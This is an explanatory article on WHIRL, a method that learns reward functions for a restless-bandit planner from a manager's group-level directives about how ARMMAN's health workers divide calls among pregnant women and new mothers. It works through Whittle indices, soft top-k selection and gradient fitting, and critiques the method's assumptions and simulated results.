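# Learning reward functions from experts' judgements about groups

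## What is group-level expert feedback, and why learn rewards from it?

Group-level expert feedback is a judgement about how a planning system divides its help among categories of people, such as "too many calls go to low-risk mothers". It is useful when a program makes thousands of small decisions and nobody can check them one by one. Researchers have developed the idea mainly through one case, a telephone health programme in India.

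The non-profit ARMMAN runs that programme. It sends pregnant women and new mothers automated voice messages, a minute or two long, matched to the stage of the pregnancy or the age of the child. Many mothers stop listening, and *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that roughly 22% drop out within the first three months. Health workers therefore phone some mothers to encourage them and sort out practical problems, but there are only a few dozen callers. *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (Jain, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) uses data from a 2021 deployment in Mumbai, where a computer program picked 71 mothers to call each week. There were 2,127 eligible mothers, after ARMMAN had set aside those who listened regularly, so calling each of them once would have taken thirty weeks.

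If the staff dislike the program's picks and want to correct them one by one, they would have to review 2,127 yes-or-no choices a week, or 21,270 over the ten weeks of the Mumbai record. Calling one mother also means not calling another, so nobody can mark a single choice right or wrong without comparing that mother with all the others. The answer also depends on what each mother would do with and without a call, and only one of these happens in any given week.

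Totals are much easier to judge. In the system that Jain and colleagues propose, a service call manager looks at summaries of the past ten weeks that show how calls were spread across income, education, language and phone ownership, and whether the mothers were listening when the call came. A bar chart is enough to show whether most calls went to better-off mothers. The manager then replies with a group directive, such as "move calls from low-risk to high-risk mothers". This is an instruction about categories, so the manager doesn't need an opinion about any particular mother.

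Jain and colleagues are surely right that a human expert cannot specify the whole sequence of decisions at this scale. But the manager could still compare a few hundred pairs of mothers, and a model could generalise from the 13 features on record. They tested their method against hand-set rewards and older learning algorithms, but not against learning from a sample of individual labels. So for now, the argument for group-level feedback rests on convenience and scale. The evidence is also narrow because most of the direct work comes from a single collaboration between ARMMAN and researchers around Milind Tambe of Harvard and Google.

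### The calling problem as a restless bandit

The program represents each mother by a small model called a Markov decision process. Her state is 1 ("engaged") if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds in the past week, and 0 otherwise. The action is to phone her or leave her alone. Each mother has four transition probabilities, which are the chances that she moves from each state to the other by next week, with and without a call. The reward function gives each state a number, and a policy is the planner's rule for choosing actions. The planner looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Later reward counts for less, because next week's reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, somewhat below 1, the following week's by γ², and so on.

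Nobody knows the transition probabilities in advance, and few mothers get enough calls for their individual probabilities to be estimated. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) therefore sorted past participants into 40 clusters with similar listening patterns and gave everyone in a cluster the same probabilities. A new mother's registration details determine which cluster she joins. Any error in the estimated probabilities carries over into the priorities.

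Thousands of such models, together with a budget of K calls a week, make up a restless bandit. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, and each mother is an "arm". In the classic multi-armed bandit, an arm's state changes only when someone pulls it. The mathematician Peter Whittle extended the model in 1988 to include arms that change state even when nobody pulls them, as mothers do when they start or stop listening whether or not anyone phones.

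*Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) explains how this extension makes the problem harder to solve. In the classic problem, with discounting and one arm pulled at a time, a simple policy is optimal: compute a score for each arm from that arm's own rewards and probabilities, then pull the arm with the highest score. When the arms are restless, such a rule is not optimal in general. An exact solution has to consider the states of all arms jointly, and 2,127 mothers with two states each have 2 to the power 2,127 joint states, a number with 641 digits. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, which counts as stronger evidence of intractability than NP-hardness.

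### The Whittle index

Whittle got round the difficulty by loosening the budget from exactly K calls every week to an average of K calls a week. An average limit can be replaced by a hypothetical payment m that the planner receives for each mother it doesn't call, with m set so that the planner makes K calls a week on average. The mothers then no longer compete for calls, so the planner can solve a separate small problem for each one.

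For one mother in state s, with reward R(s), the two options are then worth

call: R(s) + γ × (expected value of her state next week, after a call)

no call: m + R(s) + γ × (expected value of her state next week, without a call)

where the value of a state is the better of its two options, assuming best choices from then on. The Whittle index of that mother in that state is the smallest m at which the two lines are equal. It is the payment for not helping that makes the planner indifferent between helping and not helping. Where a call would do a lot of good, the payment has to be large. Each week the planner looks up everyone's index and phones the K mothers with the highest.

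The definition requires a condition called indexability, which means that as the payment rises, the set of states in which leaving the mother alone is best can only grow. Otherwise, there might be no single break-even point. Even when this condition holds, ranking by index is a heuristic. Whittle conjectured that the rule would approach the optimum as the numbers of people and calls grew in proportion. Niño-Mora recounts that Richard Weber and Gideon Weiss later showed this to be false in general but true under an extra condition that is hard to check. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2022) report in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* that the index policy usually comes close to the best solution in practice.

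The index is easiest to calculate for a planner that looks only one week ahead. Suppose a mother who is not listening has a 0.4 chance of listening next week without a call and a 0.7 chance with one. The discount factor is 0.9, and the reward is 1 for listening and 0 for not listening. The call raises her chance of listening by 0.3, so the index, which is the payment that balances this gain, is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. If the reward for listening is 2, the index doubles to 0.54.

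A planner that looks further ahead also counts the weeks after next. Suppose a mother who already listens has a 0.8 chance of listening next week without a call, and 0.9 with one. A mother won over this week is then more likely to listen in later weeks too. Her advantage over a mother who was not won over is multiplied each week by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, or 0.36 after discounting. The series 1 + 0.36 + 0.36² + … adds up to about 1.56, so her full index is 0.27 × 1.56, or about 0.42.

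A planner that ignores those later weeks can perform badly. Mate and colleagues simulated a deliberately difficult population in which some mothers miss messages now and then but return on their own, while others may leave for good once they stop. In that population, a planner that looked only at the next week did worse than picking mothers at random. The Whittle policy did well throughout.

### How a change of reward moves the index

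A mother in the two-state model has two rewards, one for each state. It looks as though both would matter. Only their difference does.

Adding a constant c to both of a mother's rewards adds c every week, whatever state she is in and whatever the planner does. Over the whole future, this comes to c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ). The values of both options rise by this amount, so the payment that balances them doesn't change. Rewards of 5 and 6 therefore give the same index as rewards of 0 and 1, and the constant can differ between mothers without affecting who gets a call.

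Subtracting the lower reward in this way turns any pair of rewards into 0 and d, where d is the worth of engagement minus the worth of non-engagement. Now multiply the rewards by a positive number. If the payment m goes up by the same factor, every term in the two lines above goes up by that factor, the better option remains the better one, and the balance holds. So the break-even payment has been multiplied too. For any positive d,

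index = d × (index when engagement is worth 1 and non-engagement 0)

and this holds for the full index as well as the one-week version. In the example with persistence, d = 2 raises 0.42 to 0.84. The same fact is visible in the algebra of Wang and colleagues, who write the index as part of the solution to a set of linear equations with the rewards alone on one side. Doubling that side doubles the solution.

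If d is zero, a call gains nothing and the index is zero. If d is negative, the planner does better when mothers do not listen. The best choices then change, and the simple multiplication holds only in the one-week case. With more than two states, an added constant still drops out, but several differences remain instead of one.

The rule greatly reduces what there is to learn. A reward function for 2,127 mothers could contain 4,254 separate numbers, but only the 2,127 differences affect the plan. Their common scale does not matter either, because doubling every difference leaves the ranking unchanged. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) state more generally that, for a single decision process, a positive linear transformation of the reward preserves the optimal policy. Doubling only one mother's difference, however, does not rescale the total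 reward, and it moves her up the list.

### What staff disliked about the default reward

The deployed system used the simplest possible reward, 1 for a mother who is engaged and 0 for one who is not. With this default reward, d equals 1 for everybody, so the ranking depends only on the transition probabilities, and the calls go to the mothers whose behaviour they are likely to change most. Mate and colleagues report that in the first week of ARMMAN's 2021 trial, all the calls under the index policy went to mothers in just four clusters, while those under a fixed calling order went to mothers in twenty.

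That is a sensible way to maximise the number of listeners, but ARMMAN's staff did not consider all listeners equally important. Jain and colleagues learned from interviews with them that the program was giving similar priority to mothers with very different risks of pregnancy complications. A lower-risk mother tends to have other resources and a social network to fall back on, so her listening matters less, but the default reward does not account for this.

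In a two-state model, the reward clearly has to make engagement worth more for high-risk mothers, but it is harder to say how much more. Suppose a call raises a low-risk mother's chance of listening from 0.4 to 0.7 and a high-risk mother's from 0.4 to 0.6. Looking one week ahead, their default indices are 0.27 and 0.18, so the high-risk mother gets the call only if her engagement is worth more than 1.5 times as much as the low-risk mother's. The threshold would be different for another pair of mothers. A manager who knows that twenty calls a week should move from one group to the other has no reason to know what multiplier would move them. That multiplier depends on the budget and on the transition probabilities of everyone near the cut-off, and it may change as mothers change state.

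The staff also cared about things other than risk, and their priorities could change over time. Jain and colleagues found no clear way to write rewards by hand for all of these goals. In their risk-score experiment, an intuitive hand-written reward spread the calls very unevenly among the high-risk mothers. The researchers decided to learn the reward from the manager's directive instead.

### Inverse reinforcement learning in outline

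Ordinary planning looks for behaviour that is good under a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function from behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is good under that function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes Ng and Russell's reason for learning a reward instead of copying behaviour directly, which is that a reward function is often a much more compact description. In the calling programme, a list of last month's calls is of little use next month, when different mothers have stopped listening. A reward that puts more weight on high-risk mothers still applies, and the planner can use it to work out a new list.

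The main obstacle from the start has been that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits all behaviour, since every policy then does equally well. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and suggested choosing the reward that makes the observed policy outperform the alternatives by the widest margin. The 2026 work reports a later objection that such methods treat the expert's behaviour as clearly better than the alternatives, whereas real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes mistaken, and may reflect considerations missing from the model's features. Other methods look for rewards that make the observed behaviour probable, which allows for occasional mistakes.

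Jain and colleagues point out two reasons the standard method fits the ARMMAN problem badly. Most inverse reinforcement learning deals with a single decision-maker in a single process, and a method that works on joint states would have to handle the same 641-digit number of them as exact planning does. The more fundamental problem is that the standard method needs demonstrations. No expert has ever chosen 71 mothers a week in the way the manager would like, and the manager has only said how the totals should change.

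### One judge of many people, or many judges of one item

Group-level feedback is a judgement about a group, as when one manager at ARMMAN judges how a group of people is treated. It is easy to confuse with the far more common practice of pooling a group's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to tune chatbots, many annotators each pick the better of two responses to a prompt. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives the pooled preference as a plain average. If Pᵢ is the probability that annotator i prefers response y to response y′, the pooled probability is (P₁ + … + Pₙ)/n. Three annotators with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 yield 0.6, and a reward model is trained to fit such averages.

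The two arrangements are open to different errors. With pooled labels, it is unclear whose preference the average represents. In the basic statistical model, all annotators share one underlying preference, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that they may differ in expertise, attention and values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies three assumptions in the usual pipeline: that each person has a preference about the response, that the task captures it, and that aggregation recovers the true signal when people disagree.

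A directive from one manager does not need the assumption about aggregation, but it still needs the other two. A manager may have no settled view on how many calls Marathi speakers should get until they see a chart of it, and "low-risk" may be a poor stand-in for what the manager has in mind. Experts can also still disagree. Jain and colleagues expect service call managers in different Indian states to give different directives, because the outcomes of such programmes vary with local advocacy and cultural norms. A single manager's directive does not show what a colleague would have said, whereas an average over annotators at least shows that people disagree.

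The two kinds of feedback also differ in how directly they bear on the reward. A comparison of two responses indicates which should score higher. If a manager asks for twenty calls to move from low-risk to high-risk mothers, the request specifies the total number of calls for each group but not which twenty mothers lose a call and which twenty gain one. A learner that works from demonstrations needs to know which mothers these are, so a person or a procedure has to choose them.

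## How can one instruction about groups become behaviour that a learner can imitate?

WHIRL (Whittle inverse reinforcement learning), which Jain and colleagues presented in December 2024, turns the manager's instruction into a constructed demonstration. A program takes the record of past calls and moves some of them in the direction the manager asked for, choosing at random which mothers gain and lose calls. It treats the edited record as if an expert had made those calls, then looks for rewards under which the planner would probably have made them too.

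### Editing the past record

The directive has the fixed form "move calls from category A to category B". Before a computer can act on it, someone has to write two functions, one that returns the members of A in a given week and one that does the same for B. Jain and colleagues worked with public health experts on these functions. Membership can depend on fixed facts, such as language or income, or on things that change, such as whether a mother is listening or when she last got a call. For the directive about risk, the categories come from a score that ARMMAN already used. A mother gets one point for education below a threshold, one for income below a threshold, and one for not owning her phone. Category A contains the mothers with 0 or 1 points, and B contains those with 2 or 3. The manager can also add a cap, such as 30 calls a week.

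For each week in the record, the program lists the mothers in A who got a call and the mothers in B who did not. It then moves a call from a randomly chosen mother on the first list to a randomly chosen mother on the second, and repeats this until one list runs out. The total number of calls that week stays the same. A second run on the same record therefore gives a different edited version, and the learner can use many versions.

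Suppose the planner had two calls in some week and both went to low-risk mothers, L1 and L2. Three high-risk mothers, H1, H2 and H3, got none. The program takes both calls away from L1 and L2, and there are three possible edited records:

- H1 and H2 get the calls.
- H1 and H3 get the calls.
- H2 and H3 get the calls.

Each has probability 1/3. Ten such weeks in a row would have 3 to the power 10, or 59,049, equally likely edited versions.

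The paper's pseudocode instead builds both lists with the function for category A, which would move calls from some low-risk mothers to other low-risk mothers. This is almost certainly a mistake, since the paper defines the directive with separate functions and the calls in its experiment did move to high-risk mothers.

Another oddity, harder to dismiss, is that the printed loop picks the mother who loses a call at random but goes through the mothers in B in order, so H1 and H2 would get the calls every time unless something shuffles the list. A line above the loop computes a selection probability that the loop never uses. It divides the number of eligible mothers in B by the number of calls in A, which gives 3/2 in the example, too large for a probability. The inverse, 2/3, would be the right chance for each high-risk mother. If the program applied that chance to each mother separately,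 it would move both calls only 74% of the time. This would fit a footnote in which Jain and colleagues mention that some eligible calls stay where they are. Their released code should settle what the program does.

### How neutral are the random choices?

Jain and colleagues justify the random choices by the principle of maximum entropy, which they take from a 1957 paper by the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over a set of possibilities, and it is highest when all are equally likely. The principle is to respect what is known and otherwise favour no possibility over another. They prove that the editing program achieves maximum entropy. Their argument is that if two edited records had different probabilities, the odds of some choice in some week would have to be uneven, but the program makes every choice with even odds.

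This shows that the records the program can produce are equally likely, but not that it can produce every record that satisfies the directive. "Move calls from low-risk to high-risk mothers" contains no number, so moving only one of the two calls would also satisfy it. There are six ways to do that, because either low-risk mother can lose her call and any of the three high-risk mothers can gain it. Together with the three records that move both calls, that makes nine. Choosing among all nine with equal probability would move 1.33 calls on average, whereas the program moves two. Moving as many calls as possible is a design choice that neither the manager's words nor the entropy principle requires. A manager who wants a smaller change has to ask for a cap on the number of calls moved.

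### From priority scores to probabilities

The learner next needs a rule that connects rewards to calls. The ordinary index policy calls each mother with probability 1 or 0. The three records in the example all start from the same states, so such a strict ranking can reproduce only one of them and gives the other two a probability of zero.

A strict ranking also makes it hard to improve the rewards in small steps. If a mother is just below the cut-off, raising her index slightly changes nothing until she overtakes someone, and then her probability of being selected jumps from 0 to 1. The slope of that probability is zero almost everywhere, so it doesn't show which way to change her reward.

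Xie, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Top-k Operator with Optimal Transport*, replaced the jump with a smooth curve. They treat selection as a transport problem, in which every candidate has the same amount of mass to send to one of two places, "selected" or "not selected". The total for each place is fixed, and the aim is to keep the cost of transport low. The cheapest plan sends all of a candidate's mass to one place. An extra entropy term with weight ε makes it worthwhile to split the mass, and the share that goes to "selected" becomes a probability. When the rule picks the highest indices, the solution works out as

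pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(Wᵢ − c)/ε))

where Wᵢ is the Whittle index of mother i in her current state, pᵢ is the probability that she gets a call, and c is a cut-off set so that all the probabilities add up to K. This is soft top-k selection.

Suppose three mothers with indices of 0.42, 0.40 and 0.20 are candidates for one call. With ε = 0.01, their chances of receiving it are about 88%, 12% and practically zero. With ε = 0.1, they are about 54%, 44% and 1%. As ε approaches zero, selection approaches the strict ranking. Jain and colleagues got their best results with ε = 0.01.

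Xie and colleagues prove that the soft rule stays close to the strict one when ε is small compared with the gap between the last candidate selected and the first one left out. In the calling programme that gap will often be zero. Mothers in the same cluster share their transition probabilities, so under the default reward those in the same state have the same index. The soft rule then gives them equal chances, which seems sensible.

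Soft selection is useful because the learner has to fit several edited records that disagree with one another. Jain and colleagues add that it captures the bounded rationality of human planners, who do not always pick the best option. This second reason is weaker, because no human planner made the decisions in a constructed demonstration, and its irregularities come from the random editing.

### What makes a reward fit

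The probability of a whole record is a product of two kinds of factors: the chance that the policy takes each recorded action, and the chance that each mother then moves to her recorded next state. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log P(record) = Σ log P(next state | state, action) + Σ log P(action | states, rewards)

where both sums run over all mothers and weeks. The first contains only transition probabilities, which the learner takes as known. It is the same number whatever the rewards are, so it drops out of the search. WHIRL maximises the second sum, added up over all the edited records. A mother who got a call contributes log pᵢ, and a mother who did not contributes log(1 − pᵢ).

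In the example, each high-risk mother gets a call in two of the three records, and the low-risk mothers never do. Averaged over the three records, each high-risk mother therefore contributes

(2/3) log p + (1/3) log(1 − p)

and each low-risk mother contributes log(1 − p). The total is highest when p is 2/3 for each high-risk mother and 0 for each low-risk one. Those probabilities add up to two calls, so they respect the budget.

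WHIRL starts with all rewards at zero, so all five indices are zero, each mother has a 2/5 chance of a call, and the average log-likelihood is −3.37 (in natural logarithms). To approach the best possible value, −1.91, the learner has to give the three high-risk mothers equal indices and the low-risk mothers lower ones. A small gap is enough. With ε = 0.01, a gap of 0.03 leaves each low-risk mother with only a 0.5% chance of a call, and widening it further improves the fit very little.

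The result also depends on how many edited versions the learner sees. With only the first of the three records, the best fit would give H3 no chance of a call, and the result of a coin toss would look like an expert's preference. Jain and colleagues write that their method created 2,127 expert trajectories for the Mumbai data. This is also the number of mothers, so it may mean a single edited version of the record. If all 71 weekly calls went at random to the 597 high-risk mothers in the data, about 28% of them would still get no call in ten weeks. A learner with one version could wrongly infer that these mothers had low priority. Using many versions reduces this error because the chance differences between mothers average out.

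### The chain rule

To improve the rewards step by step, WHIRL needs to know how the log-likelihood changes when one reward changes a little. The reward affects the index, the index affects the call probabilities, and these affect the log-likelihood. The chain rule multiplies the three effects:

dL/dR = dL/dπ × dπ/dW × dW/dR

where L is the log-likelihood, π the soft policy, W the indices and R the rewards.

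With the formula for soft selection above, the first two factors together reduce to

dL/dWᵢ = (2/ε) × (aᵢ − pᵢ)

where aᵢ is 1 if mother i gets a call in the edited record and 0 if she does not. The cut-off c also shifts when an index changes, but this has no effect on the result, because the recorded calls and the probabilities both add up to K. So a mother's index should rise if she gets more calls in the edited records than the current policy would give her. At the first step of the example, the difference is 2/3 − 2/5, or about 0.27, for each high-risk mother and −0.4 for each low-risk one.

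Because these differences always add up to zero and the rewards start at zero, some indices have to go below zero, in this case those of L1 and L2. A negative index means that the fitted reward is higher when the mother doesn't listen than when she does. Nobody at ARMMAN thinks that not listening is better, but the published algorithm doesn't prevent negative indices. They do little harm to the call list, because soft selection depends only on the differences between indices, but the fitted numbers don't measure the worth of each mother's engagement.

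The last factor, dW/dR, is harder to compute because programs usually find an index by trying different payments until calling and not calling are equally good, and this search can't be differentiated. Wang and colleagues run the search first, then check which option is best in each state at the break-even payment and write down the equations that hold there, which can be differentiated. For M states, there are M + 1 equations and M + 1 unknowns. The unknowns are the value of each state and the index itself. Wang and colleagues used the equations to train a model of the transition probabilities. Jain and colleagues keep those probabilities fixed and differentiate with respect to the rewards.

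The mother from the earlier example, whose full index was 0.42, shows how this works. With V₀ and V₁ for the values of not listening and listening, and the same probabilities and discount factor as before, the equations for her index m when she is not listening are

V₀ = m + R₀ + 0.9 × (0.6 V₀ + 0.4 V₁)

V₀ = R₀ + 0.9 × (0.3 V₀ + 0.7 V₁)

V₁ = m + R₁ + 0.9 × (0.2 V₀ + 0.8 V₁)

The top two equations make calling and not calling equally good while she is not listening. The bottom one holds because, at this payment, leaving her alone is better than calling once she is listening. Solving the equations gives her index, m = 0.42 × (R₁ − R₀). Raising her reward for listening by 0.1 raises her index by 0.042, and raising her reward for not listening by 0.1 lowers it by the same amount.

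WHIRL multiplies the three factors for every mother, adjusts all the rewards slightly, recomputes the indices and starts again. Jain and colleagues report that it settles after 30 rounds.

### The cost of each step

The method can handle thousands of mothers because it never builds their joint states. Soft selection takes time proportional to the number of mothers, N, and each mother has her own small set of equations. Jain and colleagues say a step takes on the order of N × M^ω operations, where M is the number of states and ω, about 2.37, is the exponent of the fastest known method for inverting a matrix. Wang and colleagues give N × M^(ω+1) for essentially the same calculation, which looks more careful because every mother has M indices and each index needs its own equations. With two states, the counts differ only by a factor of two. For the Mumbai data, a step involves 4,254 sets of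 three equations.

Adding one more mother increases that work by about 0.05%, but would at least double it in a model of joint states, where the work grows exponentially with the number of mothers.

### What equal chances imply about the rewards

Giving every high-risk mother the same chance of a call requires giving them equal indices. A mother's index is her default index times the worth of her engagement, so a mother with a lower default index must have her engagement valued more highly. The manager probably does not want this, even though equal chances look neutral.

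Suppose a call raises the chance of listening by 0.2 for H1, 0.1 for H2 and 0.3 for H3. With a one-week lookahead, their default indices are 0.18, 0.09 and 0.27. To make the three indices equal, the reward for H2's engagement must be twice the reward for H1's and three times the reward for H3's. The fitted reward is therefore highest for the mother a call helps least. The manager asked only for more calls to high-risk mothers, and would presumably prefer those calls to go to the mothers they help most.

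This is probably the most serious weakness of the construction. The program chooses at random because the manager has said nothing about individual mothers, but the learner treats that choice as a deliberate preference for equal treatment. The program could instead give the moved calls to the high-risk mothers with the highest default indices. That would preserve the planner's information about who responds to calls, but it would also assume that the default reward ranks mothers correctly within the group. A manager who notices the problem can also add a condition to the definition of category B, so that it favours mothers for whom a call makes a larger difference. One of the directives that Jain and colleagues tried moves calls towards such mothers.

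Everything the directive leaves out poses a similar difficulty. If the manager objects only to the split by risk, the edited record keeps many of the old program's other choices, such as how it divided calls among languages. The learner then fits these as expert behaviour too. This is reasonable if the manager studied the language chart and was content with it, but less reasonable if the manager never looked at it.

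### Old states, new calls

The editing changes the calls but not what happened after them. Suppose H1 was not listening in week 3, got no call, and was still not listening in week 4. The edited record gives her a call in week 3 but still shows her not listening in week 4, although a call would have given her a 0.6 chance of listening by then. A directive that targets mothers who are not listening could therefore give her another call. The opposite error can occur for L1, who may be listening in week 4 only because of a call that the editing removed.

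The transition terms would reflect some of this, because the edited sequence of calls and states is often less probable than the real one. But they drop out of the fit, so the fit does not penalise an improbable history.

A good defence of the method is that WHIRL fits the choice of calls given the states. If it is right to phone a high-risk mother who has stopped listening, it is right however she came to stop. The old states therefore distort the mix of examples more than they distort what the learner infers from each one. The record will contain too few high-risk mothers who have started listening after a call, so the learner will have little evidence of what the manager would want for them.

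The error also affects few states. If a call changes the chance of listening by 0.2 for the mother who gains it and by 0.3 for the one who loses it, each moved call makes an average of 0.5 states wrong the following week. Even if all 71 calls in a Mumbai week moved, about 35 of the 2,127 states would be wrong the week after, or less than 2%. But these errors all concern mothers whose calls the program has just moved, and some would last more than a week. The program already has the transition probabilities, so it could reduce the problem by drawing new states from them after each edit, but the published version does not.

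### The manager's approval

WHIRL does simulate new states later, when it shows the manager what the new rewards would do. Jain and colleagues describe a loop of four steps:

1. The manager looks at charts of the past ten weeks and gives a directive.
2. The program edits the record and fits new rewards to it.
3. In a what-if analysis, it simulates the coming weeks under the old and the new rewards, and shows the manager how the calls and the listening would differ.
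4. If the manager approves, the planner uses the new rewards for the same mothers from the next week on. If not, the manager gives new feedback and the program returns to step 2.

Jain and colleagues rely on the third step as a safeguard against mistaken directives. It can also expose some faults in the method itself, because the manager judges the resulting calls and doesn't need to understand the rewards. If the editing moved more calls than the manager intended, the chart will show it, and the manager can ask for a cap.

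Other faults would be harder to see. The simulation uses the same transition probabilities as the planner, so if these overstate what a call achieves, the forecast is too optimistic as well. A chart of group totals also does not show how evenly the calls are spread within a group. If the new rewards favoured the high-risk mothers who respond least, the manager would see only a small gain in listening and could not tell that a larger one was possible, because the comparison is with the old rewards, not with the best rewards that would satisfy the directive.

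The learner also learns very little from a rejection, because WHIRL does not record that the manager turned down a set of rewards, and only the next directive affects the next attempt. The loop may therefore work largely by trial and error, where each directive produces a candidate set of rewards and the manager decides whether it is good enough.

The loop would fit into ARMMAN's routine with little rebuilding. Verma and colleagues describe how the deployed system, SAHELI, produces a ranked list at the start of each week and distributes it to health workers through a mobile app, according to how many calls each can make. New rewards would change only the ranking. New mothers are a bigger obstacle, because WHIRL fits a separate reward for each mother in the past record, while health workers keep registering more mothers at home visits and in hospitals. A newly registered mother has no record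 to edit, so ARMMAN would need another rule to work out her reward from her registration details.

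## What did the constructed-demonstration method achieve in tests?

WHIRL did better than older methods on small artificial problems, and on the Mumbai data it moved calls to the groups named in the manager's directive. It had a much smaller effect on the number of mothers who listened. All of these results come from simulations, and in 2026 Verma and colleagues still described the deployed system as using the default reward.

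### Artificial problems with a known reward

Jain and colleagues first tested the learner on problems where they knew the true reward function. They generated demonstrations from that function and gave the learner only the demonstrations.

The smallest problem had two people with two states each, and the researchers ran it 64 times. They compared WHIRL with two standard kinds of inverse reinforcement learning. The maximum-entropy method finds a reward function that makes the recorded behaviour probable without favouring any behaviour more than the record supports. The Bayesian method starts with a probability for every candidate reward function and updates these probabilities from the record. WHIRL was faster and more accurate than both, and the two older methods became unusable with more than six people.

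Success on a problem with two people shows only that the learner works at all, because there is little to learn. Suppose the planner makes one call a week by strict ranking, and engagement has a positive worth for both people. There are four joint states, and in each the planner compares the two people's indices. Each person's index is their default index times the worth of their engagement, so every comparison depends only on the ratio between the two worths. Four comparisons give at most four thresholds, so the learner can find only which of at most five ranges contains the ratio.

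WHIRL's advantage in speed matters more. Six people have only 64 joint states, and a better-written program might well let the older methods handle slightly larger groups. But twenty people have more than a million joint states, so faster code would not bring those methods close to handling 2,127 people. A harder test would be to compare WHIRL with a method that fits each person separately and ignores the budget. That method would scale as easily as WHIRL, but it would make the wrong inference whenever someone went without a call only because others had a stronger claim.

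Jain and colleagues then tested WHIRL with 50, 100 and 200 people, using three demonstrations each time. The older methods cannot run at these sizes, so these tests show that WHIRL scales but not that it outperforms another method that does.

None of the artificial tests involved a group directive. Every demonstration came from a planner that was following a reward function, so a reward that explained the behaviour was certain to exist. For a constructed demonstration, such a reward may not exist, because the random edits can give a call to one high-risk mother this week and to another next week, though nothing about either of them has changed. The artificial tests therefore support the step from demonstrations to rewards, but they do not test the earlier step, in which a program turns the manager's words into demonstrations. A test of both steps could use a simulated manager who has a known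 reward, sees only the charts and replies with a directive.

### Moving calls to higher-risk mothers

The main experiment used the ten-week Mumbai record of 2,127 mothers. The directive was to move calls from mothers with risk scores of 0 and 1 to those with scores of 2 and 3. Jain and colleagues fitted rewards to the edited record and simulated the programme 60 times.

The calls moved as the manager had asked. A large shift was possible because the 597 mothers with scores of 2 or 3 made up 28% of all the mothers and would have received about 20 of the 71 weekly calls if calls had been split proportionally.

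The shift in the right direction mainly shows that the fitting worked, because the program had already moved the calls in the record and the learner was trained only to make that record probable. It also shows that rewards attached to individual mothers can produce the shift at full scale, which was not obvious beforehand. The 60 runs average out chance variation in mothers' weekly changes, but not any error in the estimated transition probabilities, because every run uses the same estimates.

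### The hand-written alternative

A manager could also try to write the new reward directly. Jain and colleagues tested one intuitive version, which gave low-risk mothers a reward of 0.3 in both states and left the high-risk mothers' rewards unchanged. It appears to give low-risk mothers some weight, but less than the others.

A mother's index depends on her two rewards only through the difference between them. For low-risk mothers that difference is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, so they get no priority. High-risk mothers keep a difference of 1, so their indices and order do not change. The planner then behaves as if the low-risk mothers had left the programme, and the high-risk mothers who respond most to calls still come first.

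An invented example with one low-risk mother, L1, and three high-risk mothers shows the effect. The planner looks one week ahead, and the high-risk mothers always have the default reward.

| L1's rewards (not listening, listening) | L1's index | H1's index | H2's index | H3's index | Order of priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 (default) | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.27 | L1, H3, H1, H2 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 (hand-written) | 0 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.27 | H3, H1, H2, L1 |
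| 0 and 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.27 | H3, H1, L1, H2 |

Someone who wanted to give L1 less weight probably had the last row in mind. L1 can still get a call ahead of a high-risk mother, but only if that mother responds much less than L1 does.

In the simulation, 388 of the 597 high-risk mothers had no chance of a call under the hand-written reward, compared with 7 under WHIRL's. Jain and colleagues make a fair point that a reward can look sensible but produce bad results, and that a manager could not easily foresee this. The comparison is weaker evidence that learning is necessary, because the hand-written reward was poor. The version in the last row would not have solved the problem for the 388 mothers either, since it also keeps the high-risk mothers in their old order.

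### Where the evenness comes from

Index policies tend to leave people out whatever the reward. *Towards Soft Fairness in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Li and Varakantham, 2022) simulated 100 people, ten of whom could get help at each of 100 steps. That was enough to help everyone ten times, yet almost half never got any help under the Whittle rule. *Planning to Fairly Allocate* (Herlihy, Prins and colleagues, 2021) also found that a small group receives all the help and the majority receives none. When transition probabilities are fixed, help often makes the largest difference for the same people every week. At ARMMAN, an index policy can pass over whole clusters, because Mate and colleagues gave all the mothers in a cluster the same probabilities.

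WHIRL spreads the calls because the editing program had already spread them at random among the high-risk mothers. So the fall from 388 to 7 comes almost entirely from how the program filled in what the expert left out, rather than from the expert's judgement.

Random selection can produce the same evenness without any expert. Li and Varakantham replace the strict ranking with a lottery in which people who would gain more from help have better odds, and they report no significant loss of total reward. Herlihy and colleagues guarantee everyone a minimum chance of help at each step and find that their policy stays competitive with other fairness methods. Both results come from simulations, but they suggest comparing WHIRL with a method that keeps the hand-written reward and draws the weekly calls by lottery among the high-risk mothers. If the lottery also left almost nobody out, evenness would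 not be a reason to learn a reward.

ARMMAN also limits how often a mother can be called. According to Mate and colleagues, a mother should receive only one service call in a set number of weeks. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) reports a stricter rule. The deployed model can select each mother only once, because ARMMAN discouraged repeated calls to women whose listening did not change. At 71 calls a week, a planner that called the high-risk mothers first, once each, would reach all 597 in the ninth week, even with the hand-written reward.

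The figure of 388 therefore suggests that the simulation allowed repeated calls. If all 710 calls over the ten weeks went to the other 209 high-risk mothers, each received an average of 3.4 calls. Under the once-only rule, WHIRL's advantage in this comparison would largely disappear, and the two rewards would differ mainly in who gets called first.

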